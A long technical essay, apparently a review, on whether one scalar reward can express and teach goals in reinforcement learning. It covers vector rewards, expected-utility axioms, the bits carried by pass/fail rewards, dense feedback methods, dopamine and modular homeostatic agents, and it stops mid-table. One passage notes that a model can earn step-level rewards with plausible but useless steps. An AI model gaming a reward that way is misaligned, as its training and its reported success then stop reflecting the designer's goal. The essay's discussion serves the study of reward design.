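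Miura's general result covers only policies without randomness. For these, multiple rewards, each with a minimum return, can pick out any set of acceptable policies, unless an acceptable policy and an unacceptable one behave identically in practice. Multiple rewards are therefore strictly more expressive than a single reward. However, the proof may use as many rewards as there are unacceptable policies, and a world with 10 states and 4 actions has more than a million policies. Far fewer rewards may often be enough.

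### Strict priorities and incomparable values

Continuity fails when one outcome is so bad that no benefit could justify any chance of it. Suppose a good day's work is worth 10 points, a poor day's work 1 point and a disaster −1,000,000. An agent that maximises its expected score will accept a one-in-a-million chance of disaster to turn a poor day into a good one, because the gamble has an expected score of about 9, compared with 1 for the poor day. A larger penalty lowers the risk the agent will accept, but no finite penalty lowers it to zero.

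*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on a 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner about preferences that satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence but may not satisfy continuity. Such preferences can still be represented numerically, but it may take a list of numbers instead of one. Two lists are compared as a dictionary orders words, by the first number, then by the second if the first numbers tie, and so on. For a single kind of disaster, two numbers are enough. The agent first minimises the chance of disaster and then, among equally safe policies, collects as much ordinary reward as it can. Because its preferences still satisfy independence, it avoids the kind of reversal that troubled the delivery robot's owner.

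In practice, a large penalty can often replace strict priority. If any two available policies either carry the same risk or differ by at least 1 in 1,000, and no policy gains more than 100 points over another, any penalty above 100,000 points ranks them as strict priority would. Strict priority is also extreme, because nearly every action changes the risk of disaster by some tiny amount. Exact ties would be rare, so the agent would hardly ever consider its ordinary work.

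Completeness is a separate problem because a single reward ranks every pair of outcomes, even those that may be incomparable. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang's observation that a stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as length or mass. Happiness and justice may be incomparable in the same way, and so may a walk on the beach and a good breakfast.

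Someone who is indifferent between two careers would choose whichever paid slightly more, but someone who can't compare them may still be unable to decide. A vector reward can represent this incomparability because Pareto dominance leaves many pairs of policies unranked, although someone still has to choose which policy the agent will run.

### How much does memory restore?

Many goals that a single reward can't express become expressible once the agent's state includes more information. On the grid, one Markov reward would be enough if the designer added the agent's last move to the state and penalised every change of direction. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) makes a similar point about animals with several drives, such as hunger and thirst. If the importance of each drive depends on circumstances, those circumstances can be part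 of the state, so having many drives doesn't by itself rule out a single reward. Some drives involve survival limits, which are harder to include.

Caution about risk is another example. Skalse and Abate compare a guaranteed return of 5 with a 50% chance of 11 and otherwise nothing. The gamble has the higher average, but many people would take the 5. Judging returns by their square roots captures this preference, since the guaranteed return is then worth 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that, with a discount factor of at least 0.5, no Markov reward can transform returns in this way across all possible histories. But if the state includes the total so far, the designer can set each step's reward to the increase in the square root of that total, and these rewards add up to the square root of the final total.

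An agent also needs memory to combine objectives with different time horizons. Suppose two objectives have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 and count equally at the start. Under the original plan, the first counts about 19 times as much as the second after five steps, because $(0.9/0.5)^5\approx 19$. Without a record of elapsed time, the agent would weigh them equally again and abandon its plan. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) proposes adding one parameter per objective to the state, which keeps the agent's preferences consistent over time.

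Remembering the full history would be impractical, since the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, but a short summary is often enough. For example, adding two running totals to the state, each a whole number from 0 to 100, multiplies the number of states by 10,201. This makes learning much harder for a method that stores a separate value for each state, but a neural network needs only two more inputs.

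Memory doesn't help with what Skalse and Abate call modal tasks, such as "always be able to return to the start", which depend on what the agent could do. If the environment is known, the designer can list the states from which return is possible and penalise all the others. But no single Markov reward works in every environment, because the list depends on the environment's layout. Adding a second Markov reward wouldn't help either, so this limit isn't due to the number of objectives.

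*The Reward Hypothesis is False* claims in its abstract to disprove Sutton's hypothesis using multi-objective, risk-averse and modal tasks. The claim is too strong for goals that a reward can express once it has memory, since Sutton's wording requires a single number but not a Markov one. The disproof is sound for goals like the coin flip between the two farms, which apply a non-linear rule to averages.

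### Are the excluded goals defective?

Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that a goal which breaks the axioms is not coherent. Bowling and colleagues support this with a condition called sequential consistency, which requires that the best way to continue not depend on events that could have happened but didn't. The delivery robot's owner violates this condition. Before the morning's coin flip, the best plan is to make a long round if the robot goes out. Once the coin has landed and the robot is going out, the long round on its own breaks the limit, so an owner who applies the same goal afresh prefers the short one. The only change is that the coin flip has ruled out a day of recharging.

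This objection is strong if there is only one robot and one day. It's weaker if the owner has a hundred robots with a shared battery. About half of them recharge each day and actually add charge to the battery, so the robots that go out should make long rounds. The owner could restore consistency by judging the whole fleet's deliveries and charge together. A single reward could express that goal, but it would have to be a reward for the fleet. The owner still couldn't write a reward for each robot that depends only on what that robot does.

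The charge that preferences are incoherent if they violate an axiom is least convincing for the completeness axiom. Abel and colleagues note that the economist Robert Aumann criticised this axiom for demanding too much of people. Someone who can't rank justice against happiness hasn't obviously made a mistake. Bowling and colleagues distinguish goals from behaviour, so evidence that people often choose irrationally doesn't show that their goals violate the axioms. In *Three Dogmas*, Abel and colleagues advise designers to learn what the axioms exclude, so that they know what they give up when they write a reward function. They don't recommend abandoning rewards.

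More expressive ways of stating goals tend to be harder to optimise. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 of them, including vector rewards and logical formulas about sequences of events. They found none that was both able to express everything the others could and straightforward to optimise with existing methods. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, point out that much of the appeal of Markov rewards has always been computational, because an agent can work out the value of a state from the values of the states that follow it.

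A goal that no single reward expresses may still be learnable. Skalse and Abate cite existing algorithms for strict priorities and for constraints, and sketch a method for any smooth utility function $U$ of the expected returns $J_1$ to $J_k$. If $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, the direction of steepest improvement is

$$\nabla_\theta U=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\partial U}{\partial J_i}\,\nabla_\theta J_i$$

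At any moment, this is the same direction as training on a weighted sum with weights $\partial U/\partial J_i$. The weights change as the policy improves. If the agent in the water example chooses A 70% of the time and B 30%, the farms average 7 and 3, and nearly all the weight goes to the second farm. The agent then chooses B more often, and the weights even out as the averages approach 5 and 5. Each training step uses an ordinary single reward, but no fixed reward would make the agent prefer the coin flip.

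## How much can an agent learn from one number per attempt?

A reward can rank every policy correctly and still give the agent very little information after each attempt. Information is measured in bits, and one bit is the amount you learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A more predictable answer gives less, so the information in a pass/fail reward depends on how often the agent succeeds.

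### Counting the bits

If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, finding out whether it did provides on average

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. The maximum is 1 bit, at $p=0.5$. An agent that succeeds once in a hundred tries gets only about 0.08 bits per attempt, because it could have predicted nearly all of its failures.

Suppose eight automatic tests check a program. If the agent sees each result separately, the results can carry up to 8 bits of information. The number of tests passed has only nine possible values, from 0 to 8, so it carries at most $\log_2 9$, or about 3.2 bits. If the agent sees only that 7 tests passed, it can't tell which one failed. The advantage of separate results shrinks if the tests tend to pass or fail together, and it disappears if they always do.

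Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) derives a similar limit for policy-gradient methods, which developers commonly use to train language models. These methods make the actions in good attempts more likely and those in bad attempts less likely. For an attempt $\tau$, the update is

$$G=A\cdot\nabla_\theta\log \pi_\theta(\tau)$$

where $A$, the advantage, is how much better the attempt scored than average. The other factor is the direction that would make the attempt more likely, which the algorithm can calculate without knowing the reward. Everything the update reveals about the reward has to come through $A$, however large the network is.

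Thinking Machines Lab trained a language model on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 answers to each. Each answer's reward supplied at most one bit, so the total was at most about 320,000 bits. Training 3 million added parameters worked as well as training all 8 billion of the model's own. At the same rate, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts supplied at most 5.3 million bits, which is less than a megabyte.

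Ordinary text is a much richer source of information than pass/fail marks. Language models first learn by predicting each token, a word or part of a word, from the ones before it. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that each token offers roughly 3 bits. At that rate, 10,000 tokens of text offer about 30,000 bits, while a pass/fail mark on an answer of the same length offers at most one.

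### What the limit leaves out

This limit applies to what an agent learns about the reward, but an agent can also learn about its world. Suppose it takes 200 steps in a maze, and at each step the way ahead is open or blocked with equal probability. It receives up to 200 bits about the layout, even if it never finds the exit and its reward is always zero. Whether it learns any of this depends on the algorithm. A basic policy-gradient method, for example, would make no update because every reward is zero.

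Some bits are also more useful than others. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that describes its explanation as speculative, argues that a reward provides few bits but that all of them concern the task, unlike most of the bits in ordinary text. Twenty bits are enough to pick one strategy from a million that the agent can already carry out, but far too few to learn a language. This would explain why outcome rewards can transform a language model within a few hundred updates, while an agent that starts from nothing may need millions of hours of play to learn a simple video game.

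### Which step was wrong?

Credit assignment means working out which actions were responsible for a result. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a standard method for training language models, does little of it. The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If 4 answers out of 16 are right, each right answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. Every token in an answer gets the same value, so if one bad step makes a ten-step proof wrong, all ten steps are penalised. Over many attempts, training still favours the good steps because they turn up more often in successful answers.

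If all 16 answers fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. With a success rate of 1 in 100, this happens to about 85% of groups.

One remedy is to reward each step separately. In theory, step rewards aren't always necessary. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that outcome rewards are not fundamentally harder to learn from if the recorded attempts cover the situations that other policies would meet. Their method resembles working out the price of each item in a shop from receipts that show only totals. It looks for step rewards $\hat r$ whose sums best match the recorded outcomes $R_i$ of attempts with $H$ steps:

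$$\hat r=\arg\min_r\sum_i\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h^i,a_h^i)-R_i\Big)^2$$

The result ignores factors that grow moderately with the number of steps, and these can be large. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) estimates that learning to check a chain of reasoning takes about 6.7 times as many examples without step labels as with them if the chain has 20 steps, and 21.7 times as many if it has 100. The two findings are compatible, since a task can be learnable in principle and still require twenty times as many examples.

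An early experiment also favoured step labels. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) trained models to grade mathematical solutions and had each grader pick the best of 500. Graders trained on step labels chose better than those trained on outcomes, at every amount of training data. However, the experiment tested choosing between finished solutions, not training the model that writes them.

Good step labels take a lot of work because people have to read every line. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes automatic substitutes, such as completing a solution many times from a given step and counting how often it succeeds. It cites evidence that these labels are often worse than human ones.

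### Learning from written feedback

When a program crashes, the error message contains much more than a fail mark. It might report a division by zero on line 73 and give the input that caused it. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use such messages in a method called SDPO. After a failed attempt, the same model sees the question again together with the message and, if it has one, a successful answer of its own. It doesn't write a new answer. It recalculates how likely each token of the old answer is, given what it now knows, and training moves the model towards these revised probabilities. For question $x$ and feedback $f$, the advantage of token $y_t$ is

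$$A_t=\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to that point. Tokens that seem mistaken in hindsight get negative values.

Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 131 competition programming problems. During training, the model received results from a random half of each problem's tests, and the final score used all of them. SDPO scored 48.8%, and an improved version of GRPO scored 41.2%. SDPO reached 41.2% with a quarter as many generated answers as GRPO.

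One experiment averaged SDPO's token values into one number per answer to separate the effect of the feedback from that of scoring every token. This did worse than full SDPO but clearly beat GRPO. So one number per answer can be much more useful if it draws on more evidence than a pass/fail check.

SDPO also outperformed GRPO on science questions and tool use with only pass/fail rewards, averaging 70.2% accuracy against 66.6%. It used the model's successful answers as feedback on its failures. The environment supplied no extra information here, so the gain came from making better use of answers the model had already written.

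Written feedback also helps before the first success, when a pass/fail reward gives the agent nothing to learn from. Nine of the programming problems were so hard that the original model had less than a 3% chance of solving them in 64 tries. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling. A model that kept the feedback in its conversation but did not train on it found one in 35.6%. Nine problems are a small sample, and the method depends on a model that can interpret the feedback. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, SDPO did worse than GRPO.

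### Learning from a teacher

In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer and a teacher model, usually a stronger one, scores each token by the probability it would have given that token. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) compares this to having a chess coach grade each move, whereas a player without a coach learns only who won.

The article cites results from Qwen3's developers on AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems. Reinforcement learning raised a model's score from 55.0% to 67.6% using 17,920 hours of processor time. On-policy distillation raised it from the same starting score to 74.4% in 1,800 hours. These figures overstate distillation's efficiency because they leave out the processor time used to train the teacher.

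Thinking Machines Lab also ran a more controlled comparison. It trained a model by reinforcement learning, then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the original. The copy caught up in fewer than 10 updates, where reinforcement learning had taken 70, and the total computation was 50 to 100 times lower. But the copy was learning a strategy that reinforcement learning had already found, so the experiment shows how quickly a dense signal can pass on a known strategy but provides little evidence about finding a new one.

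Per-token scores can be unreliable. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* reports substantial noise in the teacher's scores, because the teacher is scoring text that it would not have generated. The paper attributes the student's improvement mainly to suppressing unlikely tokens rather than to the teacher's guidance.

### Learning by predicting observations

An agent can also learn directly from what it observes. Its designers add a second term to the quantity that training minimises, which penalises the agent for wrong predictions of its next observation:

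$$L=L_{\text{reward}}+\lambda L_{\text{prediction}}$$

An agent can also learn by predicting, even though its reward is a single number that doesn't depend on how well it predicts. For example, an agent that has never found the exit of a maze can learn where the walls are, and this knowledge becomes useful once it gets a reward. *LoRA Without Regret* mentions this kind of learning as a possible exception to its estimate of one bit per attempt.

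The drawback is that much of what an agent observes has nothing to do with its task. A delivery robot with a camera could devote a large part of its network to predicting how leaves move. Someone also has to choose the weight $\lambda$, which determines how much prediction counts relative to the reward.

### The case for outcome rewards

Outcome rewards have worked much better than one would expect from the few bits they carry. Yang and colleagues credit DeepSeek-R1 with showing that automatically checked rewards can substantially improve mathematical reasoning. Thinking Machines Lab rewarded its models only for correct final answers, and they still learned to backtrack and check their work.

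An outcome reward also stays close to what the designer wants, at least when the check is sound. A reward for intermediate steps is a proxy, and a model may earn it by writing steps that look reasonable but don't lead to a solution. Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in SDPO. Its updates depend on the model's own judgement of its mistakes, so unlike GRPO's, they don't necessarily point, on average, towards a higher expected reward. Combining SDPO with GRPO helped their smallest Qwen3 model, whose judgement was poor, but slightly hurt the stronger ones.

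### Does a single reward reduce variety?

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and Druchyna (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, point out that a correct answer earns the same reward whether it is new or the thousandth copy of a familiar one. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, cite the limit that also applied to rock, paper and scissors: a single reward can never make a varied policy the only optimal one.

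Training often reduces the variety of a model's solutions. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 60% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and otherwise fails. In a simple policy-gradient setup, the first update strengthens A six times as much as B, because the model tries A six times as often.

Researchers look for this effect by counting how many problems a model solves at least once in $k$ tries. For example, a model might solve one problem half the time and another 5% of the time, and training might change these rates to 90% and zero. Its average success on a single try would rise from 27.5% to 45%. With 64 tries, the original model would almost always solve each problem at least once, but the trained model could solve only the first.

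*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) applied this test to several families of models and found that all the trained models' reasoning paths were already present in the original models. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same pattern in Qwen3-14B. After 200 training steps, success on one try rose by 2.1 percentage points, while success within 64 tries fell from 66.7% to 63.3%.

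On at least some tasks, though, reinforcement learning can extend what a model is able to solve. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications, which state exactly what a program must do. On about 300 problems with up to 256 tries each, the trained model solved 96.3%, compared with 85.7% for the starting version. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting version didn't, and missed one that the starting version solved.

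Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues tested whether a vector reward preserves variety. In *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026), their method (VPO) has the model write a set $S$ of three answers in one go. It draws many random weightings $w$ of the reward's components, finds the best answer in the set under each, and averages their scores:

$$R(S)=\mathbb{E}_w\Big[\max_{y\in S} w^\top r(y)\Big]$$

A set of answers scores well if they have different strengths. In one task below, MuSiQue, the questions require facts from several paragraphs, and there are separate rewards for citing each paragraph and for the answer. The other task is a text maze with rewards for gold, diamonds, avoiding lava and reaching the exit. The final score always used the same fixed weights as GRPO's training. Variety is the average difference between the reward vectors of a model's answers.

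| Training | MuSiQue, best of 30 | MuSiQue, variety | Maze, best of 30 | Maze, variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.423 | 0.634 | 0.714 | 0.905 |
| GRPO | 0.728 | 0.054 | 0.432 | 0.003 |
| Max@k | 0.802 | 0.175 | 0.577 | 0.671 |
| VPO | 0.832 | 0.587 | 0.593 | 1.006 |

GRPO almost eliminated variety in the model's answers on both tasks. In the maze, the GRPO-trained model's best answer out of 30 scored no higher than its best out of 3, and with 30 tries the untrained model beat every trained one.

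VPO beat GRPO on both tasks, but most of the improvement doesn't require a vector. Max@k trains on the same fixed sum as GRPO but rewards the best of several answers instead of each answer separately. It achieved about 70% of VPO's gain over GRPO on MuSiQue and 90% in the maze. Using random weights without sets of answers gave no gain on MuSiQue. The lost variety therefore seems to come more from judging each answer alone than from adding up the objectives.

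VPO's advantage also depends on having many tries. In a separate test on programming problems, GRPO was better with one try. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues then used both models in an evolutionary search on 32 problems that neither had solved in 30 tries. The VPO model kept finding solutions over 200 rounds, while the GRPO model stalled early. On a set of chatbot ratings whose five components nearly always agreed, VPO did no better than methods with a single reward.

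## Do animals and artificial agents learn better with several separate rewards?

Animals have to eat, drink, keep warm, avoid injury and reproduce. If evolution gave them a separate reward for each need, that would be some evidence that separate rewards help an agent learn, but the biology is ambiguous because a single reward can also balance many needs. Experiments on artificial agents are more informative, although several compare agents that differ in more than the number of rewards.

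### One criterion for evolution, many drives for the animal

Evolution selects for reproduction alone, but *Scalar reward is not enough* points out that animals find food, water, sex and the company of their offspring rewarding. Even a single nutrient can involve several signals. Salt affects taste receptors, sensors that respond to swallowing, and sensors that detect how concentrated the blood is. Together, their signals determine how much an animal values more salt at that moment.

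Vamplew and his co-authors argue that no single reward could combine drives such as pain and hunger, because they work on different time scales. Pain requires an immediate response, while hunger can be left for hours or days. But a single reward can also reflect urgency. If an agent loses 100 points a second from a burn and 1 point a second from an empty stomach, it will deal with the burn first. The contrast between pain and hunger shows that priorities depend on circumstances, but not that a single reward can't combine the two.

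Many neuroscientists hold the opposite view, that the brain values everything in a common currency. An animal that can reach either a stream or a fruit tree, but not both, has to compare water with food. But this argument is only about choosing, and the animal could still learn about food and water separately and compare them only when it has to act. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, note that it isn't clear whether the brain uses a common currency.

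### Does dopamine carry one signal or several?

Much of the debate about the brain concerns dopamine, a chemical that some neurons release to influence others. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes the standard hypothesis that dopamine signals the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got. The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine’s link to reward* recounts the classic evidence, a 1997 paper on monkeys that learned to associate a flash of light with juice. At first, their dopamine neurons fired when the juice arrived. After training, the neurons fired at the flash, and their activity dipped if no juice followed.

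Many reinforcement learning algorithms compute a similar error:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the return the agent predicts from state $s$. When the light comes on, the predicted return jumps before any reward arrives, so the error is positive. If every dopamine neuron broadcasts $\delta_t$, the brain learns from a single number.

More complicated tasks gave a less tidy picture. In 2019, Ben Engelhard, Ilana Witten, Nathaniel Daw and their colleagues reported recordings from mice that were finding their way through a virtual maze. Some dopamine neurons responded to visual cues and others to movement. Daw, Witten and their colleagues later proposed that each neuron calculates its error from only some of the information in the brain. If there are $N$ such neurons, the error for neuron $i$ is

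$$\delta_{i,t}=\frac{r_t}{N}+w_i\big(\gamma\phi_{i,t+1}-\phi_{i,t}\big)$$

where $\phi_i$ is one feature of the situation, such as a cue on the left, and $w_i$ is how much that feature adds to the predicted return. During the maze the neurons behave differently because their features differ. When the reward arrives they respond alike, and their errors always add up to the ordinary $\delta_t$.

The model makes several predictions about a single reward, so a hungry and thirsty mouse doesn't have separate prediction errors for food and water. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, by Mani Hamidi and Terrence Deacon, cites the model as support for keeping objectives separate, but the model provides little support for that.

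Later experiments have found other kinds of variety:

- Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine in two regions of the rat brain tracked errors in predicting neutral cues, as well as errors in predicting reward.
- In *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, dopamine in one region matched an error based only on what the animal had just seen, ignoring its other grounds for expecting a reward.
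- Bouchard, Boutin and colleagues (2026), in *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals*, found that dopamine in some regions mainly reflected reward errors, while in others it mainly reflected how intense a stimulus was.

These findings make a uniform signal unlikely, but none of them shows a separate reward for each bodily need. The theories of dopamine's variety listed in *Correctness is its own reward* don't propose one either. One theory, for example, is that some neurons make optimistic predictions and others pessimistic ones. Hamidi and Deacon also cite evidence for several independent pathways that carry rewards from inside the body and act upstream of dopamine. This is closer to a vector reward, but the pathways could still feed into one common signal.

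According to The Transmitter, a male songbird's dopamine neurons normally respond to water and to his own singing, but when a potential mate answers him, they respond to her call instead. This switch between competing needs could come from separate rewards whose priority changes, or from a single reward that depends on the situation.

Some researchers would drop the standard hypothesis. Vijay Namboodiri and his colleagues propose that dopamine prompts an animal to look back for the cause of something important. Their model predicted dopamine release better than the standard one in 11 experiments. Joe Paton, another neuroscientist, says adjusted versions of the standard model can explain most of the same data. In *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*, Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024) consider the standard hypothesis too simple but worth extending. *Reward Prediction-Error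 Fidelity* takes a similar view.

### Many needs in one number

The best reply to the argument from animal drives is homeostatic reinforcement learning. It gives an agent a body with several internal variables, such as the levels of different nutrients, each with an ideal level called a set point. The agent gains reward when its body moves closer to these set points and loses reward when it moves away.

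Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, used two nutrients, red and blue, with set points of 0. Their homeostatic reward is

$$R_t=100\,(d_t-d_{t+1}),\qquad d=s_{\text{red}}^2+s_{\text{blue}}^2$$

where $s$ is the level of each nutrient. Suppose red is at −0.8 and blue at −0.2, and a ball of food raises its nutrient by 0.1. A red ball reduces $d$ from 0.68 to 0.53 and earns 15 points. A blue ball reduces it to 0.65 and earns 3. If the two levels were the other way round, the blue ball would be worth five times as much as the red one. The reward is one number, but its priorities change with the state of the body.

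It also encourages the agent to stay healthy, not just to recover. Adding up the discounted rewards gives

$$\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,100\,(d_t-d_{t+1})=100\,d_0-100\,(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t d_{t+1}$$

The agent can't change $d_0$, its starting distance from the set points, so to maximise its return it has to keep its later distances small, especially in the near future.

Yoshida and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged animal that had to walk to its food. The animal died, ending the attempt, if either of its two nutrient levels went more than 1 unit from its set point. The full reward included small penalties for bad posture and effort, which made training easier.

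The researchers then compared the animal's diet with what biologists have observed in real ones. Suppose an animal needs 100 units of each nutrient, but its only food contains three times as much red as blue. It can't meet both targets. Real species show three typical compromises:

| Compromise | Red eaten | Blue eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Get as close as possible to the two targets overall | 120 | 40 |
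| Exceed one target by as much as it misses the other | 150 | 50 |
| Meet the red target and ignore blue | 100 | 33 |

The simulated animals reproduced all three patterns with the same reward formula. The patterns differed because of the animals' metabolism. In one version, for example, the body could use a surplus of one nutrient to make up for a shortage of the other. Changing the two nutrients' weights in the reward also changed the long-term diet.

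So an agent can balance conflicting needs in a lifelike way without separate rewards. This weakens the argument that animals must have separate rewards because they have many needs. The result doesn't show which design learns faster, since Yoshida and colleagues didn't train a version with separate rewards.

### Drives as limits

Hamidi and Deacon accept that a formula like this can combine many drives, but they object that drives often act as limits to stay within rather than quantities to maximise. Body temperature and blood acidity have lethal limits, and an animal safely within them gains little from further improvement. They give the example of gathering food while keeping risk low enough to survive.

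A goal like this can break the independence axiom, as the solar-powered delivery robot's goal did. Suppose foraging in the open yields 10 units of food with a 2% risk of death, staying in the burrow yields no food and carries no risk, and the highest acceptable risk is 1%. The best plan is to forage on half of all days, chosen at random. Like the coin flip between the two farms, this mixture can't score higher than both always foraging and always staying in the burrow under any single reward.

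The objection works only for limits on an average, and many bodily limits are not limits on an average. An animal dies when its temperature gets too high, whatever its average temperature was. A designer can handle that limit with a single reward by ending the attempt or subtracting points when the agent crosses it, much as Yoshida and colleagues did. Hamidi and Deacon's argument therefore applies better to a risk budget than to hunger or temperature.

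### One sub-agent for each need

Dulberg and colleagues tested separate rewards directly. Their agent moved around a grid with four resources, one concentrated in each corner. It had an internal level for each resource, which started at 0.5 and had a set point of 5. A level rose when the agent stood on the matching resource and otherwise fell by 1 unit every 250 steps. The agent could see only the three-by-three block of squares around it. It started in the centre, where almost nothing was in view, and had 30,000 steps to learn and survive.

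The researchers compared two designs. The single agent used one neural network to estimate the value of each move, and its reward combined all four needs. The modular agent had four smaller networks, one for each need. Each saw the same information but received a reward only for its own need. The modular agent added the four networks' estimates for each direction and moved in the direction with the highest total. Both designs had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters. The researchers chose the discount factor that worked best for the single agent.

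The main difference was in exploration. Agents of this kind usually begin by moving at random so they don't settle too early on a poor strategy. Dulberg and colleagues varied the length of this phase from 1 step to 10,000. The single agent improved as the phase got longer, while the modular agent did about equally well at every length. Even with almost no random exploration, the modular agent matched or beat the best single agents.

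The proposed explanation is that each network learns from the exploration that the others cause. When the agent is short of water, the water network's estimates dominate and take it to the water. The food network's estimates would not have sent the agent there, but that network still learns what is there and along the way. Seeking one resource therefore counts as exploration for the other three needs. This is a hypothesis, and the only other method of exploration in the experiment was random movement.

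In a second test, the researchers fixed the level of one need at 20 halfway through training, far above anything the agents had experienced. The modular agent kept its other three needs in balance, but the single agent did not and showed no clear recovery.

This looks like strong evidence that modularity makes an agent robust, but the two reward formulas offer another explanation. With $x_i$ for the distance of need $i$ from its set point, the agents earned reward for reducing

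$$D_{\text{single}}=\sqrt{x_1^4+x_2^4+x_3^4+x_4^4},\qquad D_i=x_i^2$$

A level fixed at 20 is 15 units from its set point. Suppose another need is 1 unit off. The network responsible for that need still receives 1 point for correcting it, but the single agent receives only $\sqrt{15^4+1}-\sqrt{15^4}$, or about 0.002 points. The fixed level, which the single agent can no longer change, removes almost all of its reward for correcting the other needs.

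A single reward for reducing $x_1^2+x_2^2+x_3^2+x_4^2$ would have avoided this, because correcting the other need would still have been worth 1 point. The experiment didn't test a single-reward agent with that formula, so it can't separate the effect of modularity from that of the reward formula. The exploration result is less open to this objection, since all four needs started equally far from their set points.

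The design also has a built-in weakness, because each network estimates future rewards as if it alone will choose every later move, although it shares control with the others. This hardly mattered in the experiment because the discount factor was 0.5, which makes a reward ten steps away worth about a thousandth of an immediate one. It could matter much more in tasks that require long-term planning.

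*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), by the same group, covers a wider variety of environments. Modular agents again explored without being forced to and coped better when the environment changed. They also balanced their needs better as the number of conflicting needs grew. The researchers attribute the last two advantages to exploration and to more efficient internal representations, since each network can specialize in what matters for one need.

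### A hopping robot in changing worlds

In the grid world, each design produced a single policy, or way of behaving. A multi-objective learner can also produce many policies, each with a different balance between objectives, which might help it cope with unfamiliar conditions. Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025) tested this idea in *On Generalization Across Environments in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. Peter Vamplew also led the reply to *Reward is enough*.

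One of their tasks was a version of Hopper in which properties such as floor friction and the robot's weight distribution changed after every attempt. They trained several multi-objective algorithms on separate rewards and a standard algorithm called SAC on the usual single reward, then tested them all in six versions of the task. For each multi-objective algorithm, they scored a sample of its policies with SAC's single reward and kept the highest score in each version.

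Several of the multi-objective algorithms did far better than SAC on the reward that SAC had trained on. In other tasks, the best of them beat or matched it. The behaviour of one successful algorithm suggests that having different policies for different worlds helped. In the normal world, its best policy weighted speed heavily, so the robot leaned forward and covered more ground. On a slippery floor, the best policy also weighted height, which kept the robot upright. In the hardest world, the best policy emphasised height and low effort. SAC had learned one way of moving for all six worlds, and its robot fell over in the worst conditions.

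Teoh and colleagues took some care to make the comparison fair. They gave SAC as many runs as there were sampled policies and counted its best result. All the SAC-based algorithms also came from the same software library. But three differences remain:

- Choosing the best policy for each world requires knowing how the policies perform there. A robot on an unfamiliar floor would have to try several of them first, and might fall over in the process. Repeated runs of one way of moving are no substitute for a choice between different ones.
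- Some of the winning algorithms train a whole population of policies. A fairer opponent would be a population of single-reward agents, each with different weights.
- The separate rewards included the robot's height, which the single reward leaves out. Adding a bonus for height to the single reward might have helped SAC as well.

The experiment therefore supports having a range of behaviours to choose from. It is weaker evidence that a vector reward is the only good way to produce that range. Teoh and colleagues suggest that no single weighting works best in every world, which is plausible because the robot had to move very differently on different floors. Someone could still train a separate agent for each weighting, though more weightings would require more computation.

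The same research also found that current multi-objective algorithms generalise poorly. Teoh and colleagues compared one generalist, trained on many versions of a task, with specialists trained on each version separately. They scaled each objective from 0 to 1 and measured the area covered by each set of policies (or the volume, for more than two objectives). The generalist's score is its area divided by the specialist's, so a perfect generalist would score 1. For example, a specialist policy that scores 0.8 on both of two objectives covers an area of 0.64. A generalist policy that scores 0.5 and 0.6 covers 0.30, so it scores 0.30/0.64, or about 0.47.

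| Task | Score of the best algorithm |
|---|---|
| Landing a spacecraft on the moon | 0.66 |
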